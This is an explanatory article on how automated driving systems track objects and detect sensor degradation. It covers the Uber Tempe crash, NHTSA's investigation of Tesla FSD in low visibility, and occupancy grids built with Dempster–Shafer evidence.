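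Trackers that estimate the probability that an object exists can make the same mistake. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a distant car that a lidar detector followed for some time, missed for three frames and then found again. Suppose the tracker was 99.9% sure of the car beforehand and the detector misses 5% of the time. If the tracker treats the misses as independent, the probability that the car exists falls to 0.11 after three of them, but if it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 0.875.

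To account for repeated misses, Motro and Ghosh gave each track a second estimate, the probability that the detector can currently detect the object. A run of misses then counts partly as evidence that the detector is failing, and less as evidence that the object has gone. In their tests, this raised a standard tracking score, which has a maximum of 100, only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Their tracker already accounted for objects hidden behind others, which may have left few unexplained misses to correct. The score also averages over all vehicles and gives no extra weight to the one directly ahead.

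### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving north on Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The road was dry and lit.

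According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still.

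The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a person's measured speed and direction to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the Volvo's path |
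| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
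| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

The sensors kept detecting her, and the system reported no faults. But each time the software gave her a new label, it had no history for her, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane rather than cross the road.

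The positions and lane widths in the report imply that she was crossing at roughly 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk. Projecting that motion forward in a straight line would have put her in the Volvo's lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the Volvo was 243 feet (74 metres) away, and steady braking of about 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it before it reached her. That is slightly harder than the comfortable braking in the earlier examples.

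At 1.5 seconds, the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By then the Volvo had started to slow slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the Volvo's path and it could no longer steer around her. The software treated this as an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second.

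Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in an emergency, a feature it called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began.

If the danger remained after that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If the collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact speed. In Tempe, it reached this point 0.2 seconds before impact.

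The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before impact. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the Volvo hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The pedestrian died at the scene.

The suppression made the crash worse, but the bad predictions probably mattered more. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own limits. Under those limits, the brakes needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact could have prevented the collision without emergency braking.

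### The braking system Uber had switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons: Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

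Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and engaged the brakes at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Sometimes slowing down was enough, because it gave her time to walk clear.

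These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's pedestrian detection also worked only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph around the time the simulated brakes engaged. However, a physical test supports the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 towards a moving dummy with a bicycle at the speed of the Tempe crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

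The NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced. Uber's car had a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected the pedestrian more than four seconds before Volvo's simulated brakes would have engaged. The extra sensors did not help because the software could not use their measurements.

### The probable cause and Uber's changes

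The NTSB attributed the crash primarily to the operator, as it later did with the Ford drivers. The probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

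The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of its operators and failure to address complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

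Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid. Uber also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

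Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version correctly identified the pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking early enough to prevent the crash. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the new handling of label changes, because once the software recognised her as a pedestrian, it no longer had to handle a changing label. The *Vehicle Automation Report* also notes that the new version included other changes, so the replay does not show how much keeping the history contributed.

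### Keeping an object whose label is uncertain

A driving system can reliably detect that something is moving across the road even when it can't tell whether the object is a bicycle or a pedestrian. Uber's software discarded an object's movement history when its classification changed. The remedy is to keep that history attached to the object when the label changes.

*Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a tracker for street-mounted sensors that estimates whether an object exists separately from what type of object it is. Each new object starts with a 0.5 probability of existing and the label "unclassified". How long the tracker keeps an object it can no longer detect depends on whether a map shows that the spot is hidden from the sensor, not on the object's label.

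A system that keeps every uncertain object will also keep clutter. In one case from Motro and Ghosh, a lidar detector mistook a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles beside the road for a single vehicle. Its confidence was only about 0.15 each time, but it made the same mistake in several frames in a row. In their simplified calculation, a tracker that treats false alarms as independent gives the vehicle a 99.8% probability of being real after four such detections. Repeated misses can mislead a tracker in the same way.

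Their solution was to keep tracking the doubtful object while estimating whether it was genuine. They assumed that false detections rarely move and rarely survive a change in viewing angle. In another recording, a series of weak detections came from a real vehicle, and the tracker's confidence score for it rose after its speed was measured at over 6 metres per second. Estimating whether objects were genuine improved tracking far more than allowing for persistent misses. Without this estimate, the tracking score fell from 86.6 to 81.4 with the strong detector and from 74.7 to 60.6 with the weaker one.

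The pedestrian in Tempe would have passed the movement test, since she walked steadily across the road for more than five seconds. But the software was discarding the history it needed to apply the test. Although keeping uncertain objects adds clutter to the list, it also preserves some of the evidence needed to recognise clutter. A signpost beside the road can stay on the list without making the car brake, as long as its predicted path stays out of the lane.

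The tests are much less useful for a stopped car like the ones the Fords hit. The car does not move, and its viewing angle stays almost the same as a vehicle approaches from directly behind. A false detection in the lane can also appear stationary and at a nearly constant angle, so the trade-off that Ford described remains. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Its result is weak evidence about the 45 mph roads where it had tested before, and even weaker evidence about highways.

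## Recognising that a sensor can no longer see

Uber's sensors in Tempe worked well, but the software then lost the pedestrian's history. Low sun, fog, dust, heavy rain or mud can hide an object from the sensors, so that the software receives no data about it. Degradation detection is recognising that this has happened, which gives a vehicle a reason to distrust an empty object list and to warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's camera-only system does this too late, or not at all.

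### How glare, fog, rain and dirt hide an object

Each pixel of a camera can record only so much light. If low sun pushes both a white car and the sky behind it to that limit, the difference between them is lost, and later processing can't restore it. Light scattered inside the lens also brightens the dark parts of the image, which reduces contrast even far from the sun. When a car leaves a tunnel, the whole frame is overexposed for a fraction of a second until the camera adapts.

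In fog, an object's contrast falls with distance. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so in fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast. Lidar loses more because its light crosses the fog twice. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, models the returning power as proportional to exp(−2αR), where R is the distance and α is the share of light the fog removes per metre. If the fog affects the laser as much as visible light, α is about 0.03 here, and the echo from a car at 50 metres has only 5% of its clear-air strength.

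The droplets also reflect laser light. When their reflection is stronger than the car's, the lidar records a point in mid-air, closer than the car. *Fog-FWL* (2026) examined the full signal that returns to the sensor and found that the usual way of picking out peaks discards most echoes from objects in dense fog. Its real-world recordings cover only artificial fog and nearby vehicles, so the loss in natural fog could differ.

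Heavy rain adds stray lidar points, and *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) warns that this can become a safety problem if the driving system cannot detect that the weather has changed its data. Water on the road instead makes returns from the ground go missing because it absorbs laser energy, and Possenti and colleagues list wet asphalt as a fault condition for this reason.

Fog affects radar less than cameras or lidar. Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, so the waves pass through almost unaffected. Radar can still lose range when slush or wet mud covers its housing, and water leaking into a camera, lidar or radar can disable it completely.

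Unlike the other causes, dirt usually builds up slowly. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) describes how mud splashes, dust and road debris gradually cover parts of a camera's view. A check that looks for sudden changes may never detect this buildup.

### Why the software keeps driving

A detector reports a car where it finds patterns it has learned to associate with cars. A washed-out patch of an image contains no such patterns, so the detector reports nothing there, just as it would for empty asphalt.

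In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) measured how this affects a planned path. They tested three driving models that turn camera images directly into a path, without a separate object list. They added a patch of simulated glare or dirt to images from 691 recorded scenes with a road user ahead. In one version the patch covered the road user, and in the other it covered the far side of the same image.

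The share of scenes in which the model AutoVLA planned a collision rose from 16.1% to 20.9% when dirt covered the road user. With the same dirt on the far side, it was 16.9%, within the normal variation. In 92.3% of the scenes where AutoVLA planned a collision only when the dirt was present, it planned to travel farther than with the clean image, by 5.4 metres on average. A second model, Impromptu-VLA, also held or raised its speed when the road user was hidden.

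The third model, Qwen-Drive, slowed down when dirt or glare covered the road user, and its collision rate barely changed. So a model can learn to drive cautiously when part of the view is missing. But fog, which dulls the whole image without blanking out any part, raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate from 2.4% to 11.1%. The fog result is less certain than the others, because on a separate set of scenes fog did not significantly raise the collision rate of either model tested.

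These are planned collisions in recordings, where the other road users cannot react, so the rates are weak evidence about real roads. Traffic was also slow, with a median speed of 1.9 metres per second, and the recording car was practically stationary in more than a third of the scenes. The comparison between the two positions of the patch is more reliable because nothing else differed. It also suggests that a single figure for image quality is not enough, because the same amount of dirt was harmless in one position and dangerous in the other.

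### Checking the image itself

Blockage detection looks for parts of the image that have gone blank, dark or blurred. Guo and Song's detector compares each new frame with the last one it considered clean. It divides the image into small blocks and flags a block in either of two cases:

- More than half of its pixels are saturated, when fewer than a fifth were before.
- Its texture, measured by how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, has fallen below 35% of its earlier value. Blocks that were already smooth, such as sky, don't count.

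The detector flagged 67% of the frame in simulated fog and 33% when dirt covered the hazard. It did not flag rain streaks, which leave most of the texture intact and had little effect on the planned paths. It also flagged some part of most clean frames, so a car that warned its driver about every flagged block would warn almost constantly. Guo and Song treat a frame as largely lost only when the detector flags more than a quarter of it.

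Comparing a frame with an earlier one can miss dirt that builds up slowly. If the system updates its reference with every frame that passes the check, each slightly dirtier frame becomes the standard for the next, and the texture may never drop sharply enough to trigger a warning. In the experiments, the dirt was absent from the reference and then fully present, which is much easier to detect. Keeping an older reference, such as one taken just after the last lens cleaning, would help, but the scenery will have changed since.

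A network can also be trained to recognise dirt in a single image. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained networks to label each pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. Their best initial result was 94.0% of pixels correct, compared with 87.4% for an earlier method that labels tiles of four by four pixels. The figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier network used 76,448 images, of which only 5,000 are public.

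Beránek and colleagues also found problems in the public data. The camera had recorded seven or eight nearly identical frames of each scene, and the published split put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A network could therefore score well by recognising scenes it had already seen. They made a new split to prevent this. Roughly 2,600 images, more than half of those they checked, had wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent labels.

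An accuracy of 94% does not give the rate of false warnings on the road, because about 61% of the pixels in the public images are dirty to some degree, while most cars have a clean lens most of the time. If the network also mislabels 6% of the pixels on a clean lens, every clean image will seem slightly dirty. The alarm would again need a minimum dirty area, and a small patch of mud could then hide a distant car without triggering it.

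Some driving models estimate how reliable their own sensor data is. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a model that scores each part of the camera and lidar data and relies more on the parts with better scores. The paper reports that a fault such as a colour shift may produce only a weak response, because the network's internal features hardly change. In a complete outage, the scores no longer show which data to trust, and the paper recommends adding a separate signal of sensor health.

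### Counting lidar returns from the road

A system can check its lidar against the road surface. If the sensor is 1.8 metres above a flat road, a beam tilted down by two degrees should hit the asphalt about 52 metres ahead, and a beam tilted down by one degree should hit it at about 103 metres. When fog thickens, the far returns disappear first. The system can count how many beams still return from the expected distance and compare that with the count in clear air.

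A lidar's total number of returns can stay high while it sees very little, so a check also has to consider where the returns come from. Fog, for example, produces extra returns close to the sensor as the distant ones vanish. *AVD* (2026) tested the lidar on a remotely operated wheelchair in mist, in dust and with a film over the sensor. Its check was positive when at least three returns came from within 1.1 metres ahead. Such returns persisted in these conditions, but the paper cautions that they do not show the lidar had detected the intended target. Some could have come from the cluttered background.

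The road test can also give false alarms. A wet road may return little light even though the lidar could still detect a car standing on it. A hill moves the road away from where a flat model predicts it, and a queue of traffic hides it. Asphalt also reflects weakly at such a shallow angle, so the lidar will usually lose the road before it loses the back of a car. The test is therefore a useful early warning, but it underestimates how far away the lidar can detect cars.

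Combining several signs helps with some of these cases. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes a robot that must track its own position in smoke. It notes that the density of lidar points alone may not distinguish a failing sensor from a change of surroundings or the robot's own movement. The system therefore also uses the age of the last scan, sudden shifts in the centre of the point cloud, and the disagreement between the positions it calculates from lidar and from radar. If the density falls but the two positions still agree, the robot may have entered an open area.

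### Estimating how far the sensors can see

A vehicle driving in fog can estimate how far ahead it would detect a stopped car. It can use the distance at which its detector first picks up other cars, the farthest piece of lane line its camera can follow, or the farthest road return from its lidar. If it usually first detects oncoming cars at 150 metres but detected the last five at about 60, its range has probably fallen, whatever the cause.

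Such an estimate can be too high because oncoming cars have bright headlights, and a detector may find them much farther away than an unlit car or a pedestrian in dark clothes. The estimate is also based only on cars that the system detected. On an empty road there may be no cars to measure with, which is when an empty object list most needs checking.

A vehicle may also detect that something is ahead well before it can identify it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks separately for the maximum distance at which the system detects an object and the maximum distance at which it classifies one, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

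### Signs and lane lines that ought to be visible

A map of fixed objects solves part of the empty-road problem. If the map shows a speed-limit sign 60 metres ahead and the camera does not find it, the system can recognise the missed detection. It can't do this for a stopped car, because no map shows where cars will stop.

Bayes' rule again gives the probability that the camera is degraded after a missed sign. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector finds 95% of mapped signs when the camera is working normally and 20% when glare or dirt has badly degraded it. A miss is then 16 times as likely with a degraded camera (0.80 divided by 0.05). If the probability of degradation was one in a thousand beforehand, it rises to 1.6% after one missed sign, about 20% after two and about 80% after three.

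The calculation assumes that the signs go missing independently. A truck ahead could hide all three, and a map error or a wrong estimate of the car's own position would make the camera look for every sign in the wrong place. Road workers may also have removed a sign since the map was made. The system would need to rule out a blocked line of sight and check whether the signs it does find are in the right places. Lane lines avoid some of these problems because they are nearly continuous, but they wear away, and snow can cover them.

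Detecting the landmarks is weaker evidence that a camera can see than missing them is that it can't. Traffic signs are large, bright and made to reflect headlights, so a camera may still detect one when it would miss a grey car in the same fog. A roadside sign also gives little information about glare in the middle of the lane. Guo and Song's results are a reason to test the part of the image that shows where the car is about to drive, for example by checking the lane lines at several distances.

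*PriorEye* (2026) takes a related approach, giving a driving model earlier street images of the same place, which remain clean when mud covers the car's cameras. In one example with heavy mud, the model stayed in its lane while a model without the images drifted towards the edge of the road. This shows that stored images can replace some of the missing information about the road's layout, but it does not test whether the car detects the mud. Old images also can't show a vehicle that stopped in the lane a minute ago.

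### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most capable driver-assistance system, only partially automates driving despite its name. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, a decision that remains disputed. As part of the change, Tesla developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

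On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

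On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed that evaluation (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026) and opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) under the same title, the stage its BlueCruise investigation has also reached. The new analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA learned of seven crashes from crash reports or the media and two from Tesla. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

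In 2024, the suspected defect was a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could have involved almost any part of the system. The suspected defect is now specifically the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD's degradation detection missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it, and did not respond to it.

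Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests the crash prompted the update, but NHTSA does not say so. NHTSA is separately investigating Tesla's late reporting. According to its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash.

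Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The effect could have been an earlier alert rather than an avoided crash, and Tesla identified no likely effect on the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a reliable crash rate either. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The Office of Senator Markey added in a 2026 letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the worst crashes may be among those missing from its figures.

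### From the first glare to a warning

NHTSA's July 2026 letter asks Tesla to break the system's response into time intervals for each condition that makes FSD hand over control and each level of severity.

| From | To | What a long delay would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The glare, fog or dust first comes into view | The system recognises it | The car drives on with poor data and no suspicion |
| The system recognises it | The system decides to stay engaged or disengage | The system suspects a problem but has not decided what to do |
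| The system first detects it | The driver gets an alert | The car has information that the driver lacks |
| The driver gets an alert | The system disengages | The driver has more time to take over |

The first interval, the time taken to recognise that the sensor can no longer see, is the hardest to shorten and the easiest to overlook. Even an alert issued within a tenth of a second of recognition is useless if recognition comes only in the last second before the crash. A fog bank or dust cloud may be visible before the car enters it, so a good system could warn in advance, but glare can appear suddenly when the road turns towards the sun.

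A rough example shows how little time a system has to recognise glare and alert the driver. A car travelling at 60 mph (97 km/h) is 200 metres from a stopped vehicle when glare hides the vehicle from the system. Under the NTSB braking assumptions used earlier, the driver has to start braking about 42 metres away, 5.9 seconds later. If the driver needs two seconds to respond to an alert, the system has 3.9 seconds to recognise the glare and issue the alert. If the system waits five seconds to be sure, the driver has less than one second to respond. Real response times vary widely, and the sun may also be dazzling the driver.

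NHTSA also asks which conditions the system recognises but drives through, and which it cannot recognise. The second list would be especially useful to drivers, because they cannot expect an alert in those conditions.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and what it did to study the effect on safety. Tesla may have changed the alert because drivers were getting too many, but it has not explained the decision publicly.

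Several other questions concern false alarms. NHTSA asks how often two versions of the detection software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, were right and wrong, and what thresholds they used. It also asks about each change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether it caused more missed detections. The answers could show whether Tesla made the same kind of trade-off as Ford.

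### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla has said publicly that FSD can handle these conditions. On an April 2025 earnings call, it said it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The letter also lists public statements for Tesla to confirm or correct. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Another Tesla post said that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions.

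The glare claim is partly plausible. Cameras normally process their raw readings into a picture for people to look at, and this can turn bright areas uniformly white. If photon counting means that FSD works from the raw readings, it could keep small differences in brightness that the picture would lose. It could not recover detail where a pixel had reached its physical limit or mud on the lens blocked the light. It would also help less with fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

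NHTSA has asked Tesla for its photon-counting test results, the hardware and software versions that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. That assessment is separate from the estimate of three in nine, which concerns the update to degradation detection. Until Tesla publishes tests, there is no good public evidence for the word "eliminates".

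Tesla also gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The letter describes it as particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of relying on vision alone. NHTSA has asked for the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The document is not public, and its title alone is poor evidence that Tesla's engineers wanted to keep radar.

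The letter set a deadline of 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. Tesla had said it needed six more weeks to find and compile the material. The answers about time intervals and the change to the alert were still due in August.

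No public version of Tesla's reply is known, and a complete one may never be released. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier response in the same investigation. That response concerned its robotaxi service in Austin, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

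No recall or closing notice in EA26002 was known as of early December 2026. NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would be due by about September 2027. The Chinese outlet 试驾备忘录 (2026) reports in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* that FSD version 15, released in November, adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather. The article is labelled as AI-generated and cites no test results. Even if the report is right, better speed control helps only after the system has recognised that visibility is poor.

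## Telling empty road from road that has not been seen

Fog and glare shorten a sensor's view, and even a clean sensor on a clear day can't see through a parked truck or over a crest. An object list doesn't record these gaps, because it has no entry for either empty road or road that no sensor measured. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes proposed the occupancy grid in 1985. It divides the area around the vehicle into small cells and keeps an estimate for each one. If the grid can mark a cell as occupied, free or unknown, the planner can drive normally through free cells and allow for a hidden car in the unknown ones.

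### How a laser pulse updates the grid

A lidar pulse that returns from a car 20 metres away must have crossed the space before the car without hitting anything. The software therefore lowers its occupancy estimate for the cells the pulse crossed and raises it for the cell the pulse hit. It leaves the estimate for cells behind the car unchanged, because the pulse never reached them. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) describes this basic model for a noise-free camera, radar or lidar.

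A lidar pulse can pass under a car, between the wheels, and return from the road beyond. If the software counted every cell on that path as free, it would erase the car from the grid. *Mapping LiDAR and Camera Measurements in a Dual Top-View Grid Representation* (2022) avoids this by accepting evidence of free space only within a band of heights where a pulse is very unlikely to get through an occupied cell.

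A lidar pulse that never returns may have gone off into the sky, or a wet road or dark car may have absorbed it. Software that assumes the pulse crossed empty space up to the lidar's full range could mark the cells a dark car occupies as free. Leaving cells unknown when no pulse returns is safer, although a wet road will then produce many unknown cells.

A free cell is also not necessarily drivable, as *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* (2021) points out. A flat lawn is as free of obstacles as the road beside it, so the vehicle still needs to identify which free cells are road.

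### Adding up the readings

A grid usually stores the probability p that a cell is occupied as log-odds, because the software can then combine readings by simple addition:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

L(new) = L(old) + ln(s / (1 − s)) − L(start)

Here, s is the probability of occupancy given the new reading alone. L(start) is the value before any measurement, which is zero if p starts at 0.5. The addition assumes that errors in different readings are independent. This is the same assumption that made ten blank frames in glare look too convincing earlier.

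Suppose five cells lie in a row ahead of the lidar. In the first scan, a pulse crosses cells 1 and 2 and hits something in cell 3. In the second scan, a pulse crosses cells 1 to 3 and hits something in cell 4. No pulse reaches cell 5. For illustration, let the probability of occupancy be 0.2 given a crossing and 0.8 given a hit. Each crossing then subtracts 1.39 from a cell's log-odds, and each hit adds 1.39.

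Cells 1 and 2 end at −2.77, a probability of about 0.06. Cell 3 has one hit and one crossing, which cancel out, so its probability is 0.5. Cell 5 is still at its starting probability of 0.5 because the lidar never measured it. The grid therefore stores the same number for a cell with contradictory measurements and a cell with none.

### Separating ignorance from conflict

Dempster–Shafer theory, or evidence theory, keeps the two apart. Each cell has three numbers, called masses, that add up to 1: evidence that it is free (f), evidence that it is occupied (o), and a remainder that supports neither (u, for unknown). A cell that no pulse has reached has all its mass in u. *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (2020) gives the rule for combining two readings, known as Dempster's rule:

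K = f₁o₂ + o₁f₂

f = (f₁f₂ + f₁u₂ + u₁f₂) / (1 − K)

o = (o₁o₂ + o₁u₂ + u₁o₂) / (1 − K)

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − K)

K measures conflict, meaning how strongly one reading supports "free" while the other supports "occupied". Dividing by 1 − K makes the masses add up to 1 again.

In the row of cells, suppose each crossing assigns 0.6 to free and 0.4 to unknown, and each hit assigns 0.6 to occupied and 0.4 to unknown. For cell 3, K is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Its free mass is 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.64 = 0.375, and its occupied mass is also 0.375.

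| | Cells 1 and 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | Crossed | Hit | Behind the hit | Behind the hit |
| Second scan | Crossed | Crossed | Hit | Behind the hit |
| Probability of occupancy from log-odds | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Free / occupied / unknown | 0.84 / 0 / 0.16 | 0.375 / 0.375 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Conflict K | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

Cells 3 and 5 now look different. The conflict in cell 3 could mean that a car moved into cell 4 between the scans, or that the first pulse hit a raindrop. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models* uses evidence theory partly because conflict can help detect moving objects. Cell 5 has nothing to interpret, so the vehicle needs a better view of it.

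Yager's rule instead skips the division and adds K to the unknown mass. Cell 3 would then have 0.24 free, 0.24 occupied and 0.52 unknown. This is more cautious, but it blurs the distinction again unless the software stores K separately. The distinction also disappears if the planner uses a single probability. *A Random Finite Set Approach for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2016) calculates one by splitting the unknown mass equally between free and occupied, which puts both cells back at 0.5.

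The masses also have to fit the sensor. *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) derives them from two error rates for each sensor, one for calling an occupied cell free and one for calling a free cell occupied. As with a detector's recall, using clear-weather error rates would make the result too confident in fog.

### Planning for a car that may be there

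Once a vehicle knows which parts of the road it can't see, it can plan as if someone were there. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, developed a way to prove that a planned path is safe under that assumption. Their software finds each point where the edge of the visible area crosses a lane and places one imaginary car there, unless the lane never meets the vehicle's route or traffic in it would have to give way to the vehicle.

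The imaginary car can be anywhere along the cut, point up to 22.5 degrees to either side, and travel at any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit. From these ranges and a maximum acceleration, the software calculates the car's reachable set, which is every place it could reach over the next few seconds.

The vehicle then tests its own plan, which is to drive normally for the next 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. If this path stays clear of every reachable set, the vehicle drives the first 0.1 seconds and tests again. If it doesn't, the software tries gentler versions of the plan. If they all fail, the vehicle brakes along the path it proved safe in the previous step. It therefore always has a tested way to stop, as long as it started with one and the bounds hold. For a merge, the vehicle has to show that it can join with enough of a gap, because stopping across someone else's lane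 is not safe.

Orzechowski and colleagues simulated a T-junction where a container hid the main road until the vehicle was about two metres from the merge. The vehicle approached at 9 metres per second (32 km/h) while a car came along the main road. When the vehicle did not allow for an imaginary car in the hidden area, it kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, saw the real car and braked fully, too late to avoid a crash unless the other driver reacted. When it did allow for one, it slowed early and stopped to give way. With the same precaution on an empty main road, it would have slowed to about 2.4 metres per second (9 km/h) before it could see enough to continue.

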